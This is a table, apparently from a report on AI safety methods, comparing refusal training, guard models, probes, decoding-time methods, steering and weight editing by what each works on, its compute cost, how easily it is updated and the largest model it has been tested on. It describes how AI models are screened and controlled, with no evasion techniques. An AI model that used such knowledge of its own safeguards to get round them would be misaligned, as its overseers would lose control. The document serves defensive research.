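| Refusal or safe-completion training | Weights | None for the refusal itself, though reasoning takes time | Usually more training | Leading commercial models |
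| Guard models | Text only | One or more extra model runs, from about 15 milliseconds for a small guard | Easy if the guard accepts written rules, otherwise retraining | Leading commercial models |
| Probes | Activations | Often 1 or 2 percent more computing | New examples and a short training run | Leading commercial models |
| Decoding-time methods | Token scores, often activations or a second model | From a few percent to double the computing, more with repeated attempts | Strength is easy to change, but new harms need a new expert or value function | 13 billion parameters |
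| Steering | Activations | Very little for a fixed vector, more for adaptive forms | Strength is easy to change, but new harms may need a new vector | 72 billion for a simple vector, 32 billion with a gate |
| Weight editing | Weights | None | A new edit, and a separate copy of the model for each policy | 9 billion parameters |

Two-stage screening can greatly reduce the compute that guard models need. The models in the last three rows are small partly because academic researchers can't access the activations or weights of closed models. Only the developers of those models can test whether these methods work on the largest ones.
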